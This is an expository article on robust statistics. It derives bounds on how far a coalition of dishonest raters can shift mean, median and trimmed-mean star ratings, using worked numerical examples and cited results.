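# How far dishonest raters can shift an aggregate score: bounds from robust statistics

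## What an aggregate score is and how dishonest raters can shift it

An aggregate score is a single number that summarises many ratings of one item. Shops publish these scores for products and booking sites for hotels, and a marketplace can score a seller or a software agent in the same way. On the common five-star scale, each rater gives a whole number from 1 to 5, and an aggregation rule, or aggregate for short, turns the list of ratings into the score. The most familiar aggregate is the mean, but the median and the trimmed mean also matter throughout the subject. The median is the middle rating in sorted order, or the point halfway between the two middle ratings when there is an even number of them. The trimmed mean is the average of the ratings left after discarding a fixed share of the highest and of the lowest.

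Buyers act on these scores, which gives some people a reason to falsify them. A seller may pay for five-star ratings of its own goods or one-star ratings of a rival's. Robust statistics, the study of estimates from partly corrupted data, gives bounds on how far such raters can move a score. Its founders mostly had faulty measurements in mind, but their definitions also cover deliberate falsification because they take the worst case over every possible set of false values.

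### The coalition

The usual analysis assumes that the dishonest raters form a coalition that sees every honest rating before it acts, knows the aggregate, and can coordinate any combination of ratings. The coalition is limited only by the number of ratings it controls and the ends of the scale. *The Threshold Breakdown Point* (Ke and Avella Medina, 2026) formalizes the same idea by considering every data set that differs from a given set of n values in at most m places and finding the one that moves the estimate furthest. To carry out this search, a coalition would need the knowledge assumed above.

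The assumption of an all-seeing coalition is partly realistic. Many sites publish individual ratings, and a patient coalition can work out a simple aggregation rule by watching the score change. But honest ratings usually keep arriving after the false ones, and a coalition cannot see those in advance. An upper bound on the damage an all-seeing coalition can do also holds for a weaker one, though a real coalition may do much less damage.

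The model treats the honest ratings as fixed, so it omits one effect that helps the coalition. If a run of false five-star ratings inclines later customers to rate generously, the honest ratings shift too, and no bound of this kind includes that shift.

### Adding ratings and replacing them

A coalition can either add its own ratings to the honest ones, for instance by opening new accounts, or replace honest ratings with its own. It can replace them by hijacking accounts, bribing customers who would otherwise have rated truthfully, or getting the site to delete genuine reviews and posting others in their place.

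The dishonest share, written ε, is the fraction of all ratings that the coalition controls. If it replaces k ratings out of n, then ε = k/n. If it adds k ratings to n honest ones, the total grows and

ε = k/(n + k), or equivalently k = εn/(1 − ε).

The second form gives the number of false ratings needed to reach a given share of the total. With 100 honest ratings, a 20% share takes 25 added false ratings, a third takes 50, and a half takes 100.

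Serfling (2009), in *Inequalities Relating Addition and Replacement Type Finite Sample Breakdown Points*, relates adding ratings to replacing them by observing that replacing k ratings is the same as deleting k and then adding k to those that remain. A coalition that replaces ratings can therefore choose which honest ones disappear, which makes it stronger than a coalition of the same share that only adds ratings. *Fast robust correlation for high-dimensional data* (2017) gives the corresponding result for large samples. Adding data is the special case of replacing it in which the lost data are representative of the whole, so an estimate can never withstand a larger share of replaced data than of added data.

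Dishonest raters with a given share of the ratings can shift the mean further by replacing honest ratings than by adding new ones. Suppose 20 honest customers have given a kettle eight fives, eight fours and four threes, for a mean of 4.2. If a coalition adds five ones, it holds 20% of the ratings and lowers the mean by 0.64, to 3.56. If it instead replaces four of the fives with ones, it also holds 20% but lowers the mean by 0.8, to 3.4.

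Whether a coalition adds false values or replaces honest ones matters much less for the share at which an estimate fails altogether. To move the median of 21 unbounded values as far as it likes, a coalition must add 21 false values, which is 50% of the new total, or replace 11, which is 52%. Serfling proves that the two percentages always approach the same limit as the data set grows, so in large data sets one estimate's figure for addition can reasonably be compared with another's for replacement. This applies only to the point of failure. At smaller shares, adding and replacing can move a score by different amounts, as the kettle shows.

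### Shift and breakdown point

The shift is the distance between the score with the coalition present and the score from the honest ratings alone. It measures only the coalition's effect, not sampling error. If twenty honest customers are a poor sample of all buyers, their score will be inaccurate even without a coalition.

If the honest mean is μ and the coalition adds ratings that all equal v, the new mean is (1 − ε)μ + εv, so the shift is ε times the distance between v and μ. Ratings run from one to five stars, so that distance is at most four and the shift is at most 4ε. Adding ratings reaches this limit only when every honest rating is at one end of the scale, while replacing ratings reaches it whenever there are enough fives to turn into ones.

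Ke and Avella Medina define two measures of this relation. The "m-sensitivity" is the largest shift that changing m values can cause, and the "threshold breakdown point" is the smallest share of values that must be changed to cause a shift of a chosen size. In the kettle example, each five that becomes a one lowers the mean by 0.2. Changing three ratings can lower it by 0.6, and three out of 20, or 15%, is the smallest share that can move it by at least half a star.

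The breakdown point, the older and better-known measure, is the smallest share of dishonest raters that can push an aggregate arbitrarily far. *Breakdown and Groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) traces the idea to Frank Hampel's 1968 doctoral thesis and a 1971 article, and its further development to Peter Huber and to a 1983 chapter by David Donoho and Huber, which gave a version for finite samples. On unbounded data, one false value out of n can move the mean any distance, so the mean's breakdown point is 1/n, while the median's is about one half.

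That definition does not work for star ratings. It calls an estimate broken when the shift can grow without limit, but no shift on a scale from 1 to 5 can exceed four. Taken literally, it makes every aggregate of star ratings unbreakable. Davies and Gather note more generally that anyone who knows the range of possible values in advance can build an estimate with a breakdown point of 1 by keeping the estimate inside that range. They defend the use of infinity in the definition because it simplifies the concept, as taking a limit simplifies the derivative, but a five-star scale has no such limit to take.

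The natural repair is to count the score as broken when it reaches an end of the scale. *Trimming Stability Selection increases variable selection robustness* (2021) <br> 

describes this option for any estimate that must stay inside a closed and bounded set. *Trimming Stability Selection increases variable selection robustness* also records a dispute over whether reaching the boundary should count as breakdown at all. The doubt is reasonable for ratings, because an excellent product can earn a score of 5 honestly.

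The end-of-scale test also misleads for the kettle, whose honest median is 4. If the coalition adds five fives, 13 of the 25 ratings are fives and the median rises to 5, the top of the scale, at a dishonest share of only 20%. Lowering the median to 1 takes 21 added ones, a share of 51%. The mean never reaches either end exactly, however many ratings the coalition adds, so it looks sturdier than the median by this test. Yet five added ones lower the mean by 0.64 and leave the median unchanged. Davies and Gather (2007) make the related point in *The Breakdown Point* that a breakdown point depends on the particular sample and measure of distance. The dependence on the sample is especially strong on a bounded scale, since honest ratings may already sit at the end that the coalition wants to reach.

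The breakdown point alone is a weak summary of how far dishonest raters can shift a star rating. *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis* (2023) reaches the same conclusion for rankings, where distances are also bounded, and recommends using the whole curve of damage against the share of dishonest raters. For star ratings, that curve shows the largest possible shift at each share ε, and the breakdown point is the share at which the score can be pushed to an end of the scale.

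### The contamination model

All of these measures take ε as given. The contamination model is the assumption that at most a known share of the data is arbitrary and that the rest is honest. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, credits John Tukey's 1960 paper on contaminated distributions with recognising the underlying problem, which is that some standard procedures are extremely sensitive to departures too small to notice. Huber's own version, from 1964, describes the source of the data. In lecture notes on the subject, Loh writes it as

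F = (1 − ε)F₀ + εH,

where F₀ is the distribution of honest values, H is any distribution whatever, and F is the mixture from which the observed values come. The mean of F can lie anywhere, because nothing restricts the mean of H. With stars, the mean of H must lie between 1 and 5, which leads back to the limit of 4ε.

Huber's mixture is slightly less adversarial than the coalition described above, because its false values come from a fixed H that does not depend on which honest values were drawn. Donoho and Huber's finite version removes this restriction. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) describes it as starting with a fixed set of good observations and adding arbitrary values chosen to do the most harm, which is the same as adding k ratings to n honest ones.

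Tukey's concern with contamination that is hard to see applies well to ratings. A reading of 5,000 among measurements near 5 is easy to spot, but a false one-star rating can't be identified from its value alone, because honest raters also give one star.

The operator has to choose ε, since the model does not specify it. If the operator plans for 5% and the coalition holds 30%, the guarantee no longer holds, but planning for nearly half may discard much of what honest raters reported. Huber thought that insisting uncritically on a breakdown point near 50% was as foolish as uncritically using a procedure with one below 5%.

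### A small share of a platform can be most of an item

The relevant ε is the dishonest share of one item's ratings, which can differ greatly from the dishonest share of all accounts. Fifty false accounts on a platform with 100,000 accounts are 0.05% of the total. If all fifty rate an item with 5,000 honest ratings, they contribute about 1% of its ratings, but on an item with 20 honest ratings they contribute 50 out of 70, or about 71%.

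Even if an operator is right that only one account in a thousand is false, false accounts may still make up a large share of an item's raters. A platform with a million accounts could have a thousand false ones. If each account may rate an item once, those thousand can outnumber the honest raters of any item with fewer than a thousand honest ratings. New and obscure items are the most exposed. The number of accounts may also differ from the number of people, since one person may hold many accounts (a Sybil attack, which needs a different kind of defence).

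### The running example and four positions

The same invented item will serve to compare the defences. It has 100 honest ratings:

| Stars | Honest ratings | Sum of stars |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 200 |
| 4 | 30 | 120 |
| 3 | 15 | 45 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 390 |

The honest ratings have a mean of 3.9. When they are sorted from lowest to highest, the 31st through 60th are all fours, so their median is 4.

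Researchers have given four broad answers to how far a coalition of dishonest raters can shift the score of an item like this, each based on its own assumption.

- A robust average such as the median or the trimmed mean is enough, provided that dishonest raters are a minority of those who rate the item and that the operator has a sound upper limit on their share.
- The operator can expose a coalition by comparing the whole rating records of its members with everyone else's, provided that honest tastes follow a few common patterns and that raters have rated enough items for those patterns to show.
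- Even an honest minority is enough if the operator will accept a short list of candidate scores or can obtain a few ratings known to be honest, provided that the honest ratings agree with one another closely enough to stand out as a group.
- Where identities are cheap, the operator must cap how far each one can move a score and raise the cap only as its ratings prove useful, which assumes that the operator eventually learns which ratings were right.

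## The median and trimmed mean when dishonest raters are a minority

A site that scores items with a median or a trimmed mean can limit the influence of dishonest raters without identifying them. It only has to assume that they submit fewer than half of an item's ratings or, for the trimmed mean, no more than the share it discards at each end.

If a coalition supplies fewer than half of the ratings, the median always lies between the lowest and highest honest ratings. At least half of all ratings are at or above the median, so at least one of those must be honest. The same argument applies to the ratings at or below it. The mean can fall outside the range of honest ratings.

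On a five-star scale this guarantee alone is not very useful, because honest ratings often run from 1 to 5. Calculating how far the coalition can move each average gives a tighter bound.

### The largest shift for each average

A coalition that contributes a share ε of all ratings can lower an honest mean μ by at most ε(μ − 1) and raise it by at most ε(5 − μ). Garcin, Faltings and Jurca (2009) rearrange this relation in *Aggregating Reputation Feedback* to calculate how many false ratings a given shift takes. For example, a coalition has to add 17 one-star ratings to lower the mean of a hotel with 100 ratings from 4.5 to 4.

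For the median, let F(x) be the share of honest ratings at or below x. If the coalition puts all its ratings at the top, the share of all ratings at or below x is (1 − ε)F(x). The median sits where this share reaches one half, which gives

F(x) = 1/(2(1 − ε)).

At ε = 0.1 the right-hand side is 0.556, so the coalition can raise the score from the 50th percentile of the honest ratings to about the 56th. It can lower the score to about the 44th by putting its ratings at the bottom. If honest ratings follow a normal distribution, either shift is about 0.14 standard deviations. The largest shift grows to 0.32 standard deviations at ε = 0.2, 0.57 at 0.3 and 0.97 at 0.4.

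A coalition that replaces a fraction ε of the honest ratings can remove ratings from below the median and add its own above it, which moves the median as far as the ½ + ε quantile of the honest ratings. If the coalition controls 10% of the ratings, that is the 60th percentile, a shift of 0.25 standard deviations.

When honest values are spread symmetrically around a single peak, the median has the smallest worst-case shift of any equivariant estimate. An estimate is equivariant if it rises by one star whenever every rating rises by one star. Adrover and Ruiz (2025), in *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings*, trace this result to Huber's 1964 paper.

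Sampling error comes on top of the shift. *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) gives a bound for the median of n ratings that covers both. For normal honest ratings with standard deviation σ and a dishonest share below one fifth, the squared error is at most a constant times

σ²(1/n + ε²).

The two terms are equal when ε = 1/√n. A 10% coalition on an item with 100 ratings, or a 1% coalition on an item with 10,000, adds roughly as much error as chance variation in who rated. Once n exceeds 1/ε², more ratings hardly help unless they also lower ε.

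The trimmed mean takes one more step. Suppose the operator discards a share t of all ratings at each end, and the coalition adds a share ε, no larger than t, at the bottom. The discarded bottom share then holds all the false ratings plus enough low honest ones to fill it up, while the discarded top share is entirely honest. The score is the average of the honest ratings between the quantiles

(t − ε)/(1 − ε) and 1 − t/(1 − ε).

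Trimming removes the false ratings, but they still affect which honest ratings are averaged. If honest ratings are normally distributed, 10% of raters are dishonest (ε = 0.1), and 20% of ratings are trimmed from each end (t = 0.2), the trimmed mean shifts by about 0.16 standard deviations, slightly more than the median.

If ε exceeds t, some false ratings remain after trimming and make up (ε − t)/(1 − 2t) of the ratings that are left. On an unbounded scale they can move the score any distance, so the breakdown point of the trimmed mean is t. For example, if 30% of ratings are false and 20% are trimmed from each end, one in six of the remaining ratings is false.

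### Twenty-five false ratings on the running example

Suppose a coalition adds 25 ratings to the 100 honest ones in the running example, so that it supplies 20% of the total. The table gives the score when all 25 are ones and when all 25 are fives.

| Aggregate | Honest ratings only | 25 ones added | 25 fives added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.90 | 3.32 | 4.12 |
| Median | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 20% trimmed mean | 4.17 | 3.53 | 4.47 |

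The added ratings of 1 lower the mean by 0.2 × 2.9 = 0.58. The median stays at 4 because the middle rating is now the 63rd of 125, and the fours occupy places 56 to 85. The trimmed mean falls by 0.63, more than the ordinary mean does.

Trimming did worse because it removes ratings from both ends, while the coalition added ratings at only one. Without the coalition, the operator discards the 20 lowest ratings (five ones, ten twos and five threes) and 20 fives, which raises the score above the mean, to 4.17. With the coalition, the operator discards 25 ratings from each end. The bottom 25 are all ones, so this in effect removes the coalition's ratings, but the low honest ratings that trimming would otherwise remove now count. The top 25 are all honest fives. The score is therefore the average of the 75 lowest honest ratings.

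The attacked trimmed mean is still closer to the honest mean of 3.9 than the attacked mean is, because it was higher before the attack. Trimming is the better choice here if the operator wants the published score to be near 3.9, but the plain mean is better if the goal is for an attack to change the score as little as possible.

The median's perfect result also depends on the direction of the attack. Adding 25 fives raises the median by a full star but the mean by only 0.22. The quantile formula predicts how the median responds in both directions. At ε = 0.2 the coalition can move the median to the honest quantiles 0.375 or 0.625, and the 38th of the 100 honest ratings is a four while the 63rd is a five. Adding 21 fives is enough to raise the median to five. The coalition could also lower the median to 3.5 if it turned 20 of the honest fives into ones instead of adding ratings.

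### A polarised item

An item, perhaps a political book, might have 51 honest ratings of 5 and 49 honest ratings of 1. Its median is 5, its mean is 3.04, and its 20% trimmed mean is 3.07. If a coalition adds three ratings of 1, the item has 52 ones and 51 fives, so its median drops to 1. The mean drops only to 2.98 and the trimmed mean only to 2.97.

Three ratings out of 103 are 2.9% of the total, far below the median's breakdown point of one half. Under the quantile formula, the coalition can lower the score to the honest 0.485 quantile, which is one star on this item because every honest rating below the 0.49 quantile is a one. The formula limits how many places the median can move along the sorted ratings, but the shift in stars depends on the gaps between those ratings, so a high breakdown point does not imply a small shift.

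*Robust Sparse Voting* (2022) uses a stricter standard, Lipschitz resilience, under which a group of raters can move the score by no more than a fixed multiple of its voting weight. The paper proves that neither the mean nor the median meets it. The mean fails only on an unbounded scale, but the median also fails on a five-star scale, as the polarised item shows.

One remedy is the quadratically regularized median. The ordinary median is the score with the smallest total distance to the ratings, and the regularized median adds a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from a default score. *Solidago* (2022), which describes a pipeline for collaborative scoring, shows that changing a total voting weight of w moves the result by at most w/L, where L sets the strength of the penalty. According to *Quadratically Regularized Medians in Metric and Wasserstein Spaces* (2026), the recommendation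 platform Tournesol already uses aggregates that are Lipschitz-resilient, meaning that they have this kind of bound.

A simple version with L = 10 and a default of 3 gives the polarised item a score of 3.2, and adding three ratings of 1 lowers it to 2.9. The running example scores 4 and stays there under either attack with 25 ratings. The drawback is that new items start close to the default. An item with only five honest fives scores 3.5, and it takes 20 unanimous fives to reach 5.

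### Tests on hotel, film and product ratings

Garcin and colleagues compared the mean, the median and the mode (the most common rating) on 66,306 reviews of up to 100 hotels in each of four cities, collected from a travel site in July 2007. They ranked each city's hotels by each measure, then added five-star ratings to one hotel at a time until its rank changed. The table gives the average number of added ratings this took.

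| City | Mean | Median | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 3.3 | 10.3 | 9.0 |
| Las Vegas | 5.1 | 40.6 | 23.9 |
| New York | 8.0 | 22.6 | 22.3 |
| Sydney | 1.9 | 3.6 | 3.7 |

Changing a hotel's rank took roughly two to eight times as many false ratings under the median as under the mean. The median ranking was also steadier over time. In New York, a hotel ranked by mean was more than two places from its final rank at an average of 157 points in its history, compared with 92 when ranked by median.

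The absolute numbers are small, though. Garcin and colleagues also calculate that it takes 101 false ratings to change the median of a hotel with 100 ratings, but a coalition needs that many only for complete control over the median. They give the same figure for the mode, which assumes that all 100 honest raters gave the same rating. In the running example, 11 added fours are enough to change the mode from 5 to 4.

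In the hotel results, whole-number medians left many hotels tied, and Garcin and colleagues broke ties by the number of reviews. A coalition could therefore gain a place by adding ratings that did not move the median, so the counts are an imperfect measure of how far the median shifts.

In a second experiment, described in *Rating Aggregation in Collaborative Filtering Systems*, Garcin, Faltings and colleagues (2009) tested personal recommendations using MovieLens, a data set of 100,000 film ratings by 943 users. Their system predicted a user's rating from those of the 20 most similar users, and they inserted 144 fake profiles to promote chosen films. With short recommendation lists, taking the median of the similar users' ratings kept the promoted films out far better than taking the weighted mean, though the mean had the lower average prediction error, 0.58 stars against 0.63. The mode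 did best with one method of breaking ties and poorly with another. When the system compared films instead of users, the choice of average made no noticeable difference to the attack.

Xie and Lui (2018), in *Mathematical Modeling of Product Rating*, ask how many ratings a product needs before its score is reliable. They treat each honest rating as an independent draw from a fixed distribution and score the product with a "majority rule", which is the mode. Suppose every biased rater gives the same rating. Let g be the share of honest raters who give the most common rating, minus the share who give the one the biased raters favour. With enough ratings, the biased raters win once their share exceeds

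g/(1 + g).

In the worked example, 25 of every 35 honest raters give two stars, four give one star and one gives five. Biased raters then need 37.5% of the ratings to make one star the mode, and 40.7% to make five stars the mode. Below these thresholds, collecting more ratings can compensate for the bias. Finding the right mode with 80% probability takes 77 ratings if everyone is honest, 93 if 10% of raters are biased towards five stars, and 182 if 20% are. If 20% of raters instead choose at random, it takes only 102.

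These thresholds are high because the honest raters in the example mostly agree. In the running example, where 40% of honest raters give five stars and 30% give four, a coalition voting four needs only about 9%.

Xie and Lui conclude that the mode needs far fewer ratings than the mean. They calculate that the mean needs 716 honest ratings to come within half a star of the right answer with 80% probability. This overstates the gap because the 716 comes from a loose inequality. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of values with a limited range, gives 74. The mode does have an advantage against biased raters. With 20% of ratings biased towards five stars, the mean in this example ends up 0.57 stars too high however many ratings arrive, while the mode converges to the right answer.

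Few TripAdvisor hotels or Amazon products have enough ratings, even if every rating is honest. Xie and Lui calculated the number of honest ratings required for the most-rated items on three sites and used the median for each site as its threshold. The threshold was met by 12.8% of 11,540 TripAdvisor hotels, 21.6% of 32,888 Amazon products and 74.1% of 4,586 eBay sellers.

### Moulin's theorem and the incentive to exaggerate

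So far the honest ratings have been fixed, but the choice of average also affects what people report. In an example from Garcin and colleagues' paper on hotels, a product has five ratings with a mean of 4, and a new rater thinks it deserves a 3. Reporting 3 brings the mean to 3.83, but reporting 1 brings it to 3.5, so exaggerating moves the mean closer to the rater's opinion.

Raters cannot gain by exaggerating when the aggregate score is the median. If a rater's honest rating is below the median, lowering it further does not change the median, and raising it above the median can only push the score up, further from what the rater wants. This argument requires single-peaked preferences, meaning that each rater has one ideal score and likes other scores less the further they are from it in either direction.

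In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin proved which rules are strategy-proof under such preferences, meaning that no rater can ever gain by misreporting. As *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (2021) states the theorem, a rule that treats all raters alike is strategy-proof exactly when it returns the median of the n ratings together with n + 1 fixed values, which Moulin called phantom voters. *Peak-Robust Voting Rules* (2026) explains that n − 1 phantoms are enough if the rule must also be efficient, meaning that no other score would suit some raters better and none worse.

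Garcin and colleagues describe the median as the only strategy-proof rule, but Moulin's result allows others. If all n − 1 phantoms are at one star, for example, the result is the lowest rating anyone gave. Nobody has a reason to exaggerate under that rule, yet a single false one-star rating sets the score. Strategy-proofness is therefore separate from resistance to a coalition, though the ordinary median has a good deal of both.

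Moulin's result extends to groups. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) notes that on single-peaked preferences a strategy-proof rule is also group strategy-proof, so no coalition can misreport to the benefit of all its members. To raise a median, somebody whose ideal score is at or below it has to report a score above it, and that person ends up worse off. Without single-peaked preferences the protection is weaker. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2026) considers only manipulations that a coalition can recognise without knowing how anyone else will vote. Even against these, non-dictatorial generalized median rules protect at best against coalitions smaller than about half the voters.

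The theorem has a larger gap when applied to dishonest raters, because it concerns the score raters want, which may have nothing to do with the item's quality. If a seller's 25 friends want a score of 5 and report 5, they are "truthful" in Moulin's sense, and they move the running example's median from 4 to 5. The argument about groups also fails when raters are paid, since a hired rater doesn't mind if the score ends up further from their personal ideal.

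The guarantee fails when raters can use fake accounts. Nehama, Todo and Yokoo (2018), in *Manipulation-resistant facility location mechanisms for ZV-line graphs*, observe that under the median neither individuals nor coalitions gain by misreporting or abstaining, but a person can gain by casting several identical ballots. Some rules prevent this, such as the target rule, which Todo, Okada and Yokoo (2019) point to in *False-Name-Proof Facility Location on Discrete Structures*. The target rule fixes a score in advance, say 3. If all the ratings lie on one side of 3, it returns the rating nearest to 3, and otherwise it returns 3.

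The target rule is safe from duplicate votes because it depends only on which ratings appear at least once. For the same reason, it is nearly useless as a summary of opinion. It gives the running example a 3, and would still do so if another thousand honest customers each gave five stars.

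## The largest dishonest share any aggregate can withstand

The median fails once dishonest raters supply half of an item's ratings. No rule that uses only those ratings can do better, because the honest and dishonest halves could swap roles without changing the ratings. Suppose an item has 50 fives and 50 ones. 50 honest buyers could have liked it while a rival posted the ones, or 50 honest buyers could have disliked it while the seller paid for the fives. The ratings are the same in both cases, so any rule must give the same score. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) uses this symmetry to explain why estimation seems impossible when half the data is dishonest, and gets around the problem by returning a short list of answers instead of one.

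### Rules that move with the data

The theorem on the one-half limit covers equivariant rules, meaning that if every value shifts by the same amount, the aggregate shifts by that amount too. A coalition can break any such rule by replacing (n + 1)/2 of the n values, rounded down, such as 10 of 20 or 11 of 21. The median reaches this bound, which Rousseeuw, in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, traces to a 1982 paper by David Donoho and describes as sharp.

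The proof for 20 values compares two altered lists, one made by adding some number c to the last ten values and the other by subtracting c from the first ten. Every value in the raised list is exactly c above its counterpart in the lowered list, so an equivariant rule must give them scores that are c apart. At least one of those scores must therefore be c/2 or more from the original score. Each altered list differs from the original in only ten places, and c can be as large as the coalition likes.

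Davies and Gather point out that this proof needs one half of the altered data to be an exact shifted copy of the other half. Their example is the sample 1.5, 1.8, 1.3 together with the same three numbers moved up by a large amount. If one of the copied numbers is off by 0.01, it is easy to design an equivariant rule that withstands the shift. Rousseeuw replies that breakdown is a worst-case concept, so the exact copy is enough. His answer is the relevant one for ratings, since a coalition that sees the honest values can submit exact shifted copies of them.

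The theorem requires equivariance. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) notes that a rule that always returns the same number has a breakdown point of 1. Star ratings never fully satisfy the condition, because a five-star rating can't go up by a star. If a site gave every item a 3, no attack could shift its scores, but they would be useless. To rule out such cases, the rest of this section measures a rule's error, the distance between the published score and the mean that honest raters would produce. This error can be as large as two stars for a site that always publishes a 3.

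### The two-worlds bound

A milder form of the ambiguity at one half exists at every smaller share. Suppose an operator knows that 10% of an item's ratings are dishonest and sees 900 fives and 100 ones. If the coalition posted the ones, all 900 honest raters gave five stars and the honest mean is 5. If the coalition posted 100 of the fives, the honest ratings are 800 fives and 100 ones, with a mean of 4.56. The midpoint, 4.78, is 0.22 from each mean, and any other score is farther from one of them.

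The general version uses the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of values. For star ratings, it is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares of each star value. In the example, honest ratings are either all fives or 88.9% fives and 11.1% ones, so the distance is 0.111.

According to *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015), a dishonest coalition with share ε can make two distributions of honest ratings indistinguishable whenever their total variation distance is at most ε/(1 − ε). The proof builds one distribution of observed ratings that could arise from either.

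1. For each star value, take the larger of the probabilities that P₁ and P₂ give it. These maxima add up to 1 + d.
2. Multiply them all by 1 − ε. Their total is now (1 − ε)(1 + d), which is at most 1 because d is at most ε/(1 − ε). Put any remaining probability on any star value, and call the result F.
3. F gives every star value at least 1 − ε times its probability under P₁. What is left over has total probability ε, so F = (1 − ε)P₁ + εH₁ for some distribution H₁. In the same way, F = (1 − ε)P₂ + εH₂.
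4. A coalition that adds ratings drawn from H₁ to honest ratings from P₁ therefore produces exactly the same data as one that adds ratings from H₂ to honest ratings from P₂.
5. If the means of P₁ and P₂ are Δ apart, no score is closer than Δ/2 to both. Under any rule, the error is at least Δ/2 with probability at least one half in one of the two cases.

Nothing in these steps depends on the number of ratings, so a million ratings leave the same ambiguity as a thousand.

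On a scale of width R, the widest gap comes from the kind of pair in the example. All honest ratings are at one end in one case, and a share ε/(1 − ε) of them is at the other end in the other. The means are then Rε/(1 − ε) apart, and the unavoidable error is at least

Rε/(2(1 − ε)).

The table compares this bound on a scale from 1 to 5 with the most that added ratings can shift the plain mean.

| Dishonest share | Unavoidable error, in stars | Worst shift of the mean, in stars |
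|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.86 | 1.20 |
| 40% | 1.33 | 1.60 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 2.00 |

When half the raters are dishonest, the unavoidable error equals that of a site that always publishes 3. This gives the same one-half limit without assuming equivariance.

The mean's error is at most twice the bound, and a small correction reduces the worst-case error to the bound. The observed mean m equals (1 − ε)μ + εh, where μ is the honest mean and h is the mean of the false ratings. The operator knows only that h is between 1 and 5, so it can assume the midpoint, 3, and publish (m − 3ε)/(1 − ε). With enough ratings, this estimate is off by at most 2ε/(1 − ε), which is the bound for a five-star scale.

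In the running example, the corrected score is 3.4 after 25 added ones and 4.4 after 25 added fives, half a star from the honest mean of 3.9 in both cases. The plain mean is off by 0.58 after the ones and 0.22 after the fives. But if nobody attacks, the corrected score is 4.13, so the operator accepts an error of 0.23 to guard against a possible coalition.

Even this improvement disappears when the coalition can replace honest ratings. Suppose the operator sees 90 fives and 10 ones. The honest ratings may have been 100 fives, ten of which the coalition changed to ones, or 80 fives and 20 ones, with ten of the ones changed to fives. The honest mean is 5 in the first case and 4.2 in the second, so any estimate is off by at least 0.4 in one of them. Replacing ten ratings can shift the plain mean by at most 0.4, so no rule has a better worst case than the mean if the operator assumes nothing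 about honest ratings.

### What assumptions about honest ratings buy

A rule can beat the mean only if the operator can exclude some of the honest distributions that cause this ambiguity, usually by assuming a limit on how often honest ratings fall far from their mean.

The strongest common assumption is that honest ratings follow a normal distribution with a known standard deviation σ. If ε = 0.1, dishonest ratings can make two such distributions indistinguishable when their means are up to 0.28σ apart, so every rule has a worst-case error of at least 0.14σ. The median's largest shift at that share is also 0.14σ, and it equals the lower bound exactly at every share below one half. The median therefore has the smallest possible worst-case error for normal ratings, even among rules that are not equivariant.

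Kamath (2024) notes in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* that no rule can improve on the median's combined bound for shift and sampling error by more than a constant factor. The median's bound holds even against a coalition that sees the ratings before replacing some of them, as long as the coalition's share is below one third.

If the operator knows only that the variance is at most σ², the unavoidable error is of order σ√ε. At a dishonest share of 1%, that is ten times as large as σε. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019) give a simple example in *Robust multivariate mean estimation*. Suppose honest values are 0 with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise σ/√ε or −σ/√ε with equal probability. Their mean is 0 and their variance is σ². About ε/2 of the values are high, and the coalition can turn them all into zeros. The result looks like an honest sample from a distribution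 with no high values, whose mean is lower by σ√ε/2. A coalition can therefore erase an honest minority whose extreme opinions affect the mean.

Lugosi and Mendelson also show that a variant of the trimmed mean attains this rate. It splits the data in half and uses one half to find a low and a high cut-off. In the other half, it replaces any value beyond a cut-off with that cut-off, then averages that half. The cut-offs depend on the dishonest share, but an upper limit on that share is enough to set them. Kamath adds that not knowing the share usually matters little in theory, although there are exceptions when the spread of the honest data is unknown too.

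The median does not achieve the σ√ε rate because a skewed distribution can have a median far from its mean. On the polarised item, the median is almost two stars from the mean before any coalition acts.

*A Unified Approach to Robust Mean Estimation* (2019) covers distributions with a bounded 2k-th moment, which is the average 2k-th power of the distance from the mean. The best achievable error is then of order σε^(1 − 1/(2k)). This is the bounded-variance rate when k = 1, and it gets closer to σε as k increases.

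| Assumption on honest ratings | Order of the unavoidable error | A rule that attains it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the ends of the scale, R apart | Rε | Mean |
| Variance at most σ² | σ√ε | Average with cut-offs |
| Tails no heavier than a normal distribution's | σε√log(1/ε) | Average with cut-offs |
| Normal with standard deviation σ | σε | Median |

These are rates, and the constants multiplying them can be large. At a dishonest share of 1%, Lugosi and Mendelson's general guarantee for the average with cut-offs allows an error of 2.8 standard deviations, before sampling error. In the running example, where the standard deviation is 1.18 stars, that is more than three stars, although 1% of false ratings can move the plain mean by at most 0.04 stars.

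A limit on the variance often adds little on a five-star scale, even ignoring the constants. For the running example, σ√ε is smaller than 4ε only when the dishonest share exceeds about 9%; below that, the ends of the scale give the tighter limit. The variance limit helps most when honest raters nearly agree. With a standard deviation of 0.3 stars and 10% dishonest ratings, σ√ε is 0.09, while the mean can shift by up to 0.4.

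### Combining experts' forecasts

The trimmed mean is also the best possible rule for a different problem, combining experts' reports to predict a fact. *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2024) considers n experts who each report "high" or "low" on a yes-or-no question, such as whether it will rain tomorrow. Of these experts, k are dishonest, know the true answer and the other reports, and can collude. The honest experts are equally accurate, but their errors may be correlated in ways the operator does not know.

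Guo and Kong judge a rule by its regret, which is its expected loss minus that of an ideal forecaster who sees only the honest reports and knows exactly how they are correlated. The loss is the absolute difference between the forecast, a number from 0 to 1, and the truth. They look for the rule with the smallest worst-case regret. Without dishonest experts, that rule is the plain average. With k dishonest experts, it is the trimmed mean that discards the k highest and k lowest reports, as long as the dishonest share is not too large.

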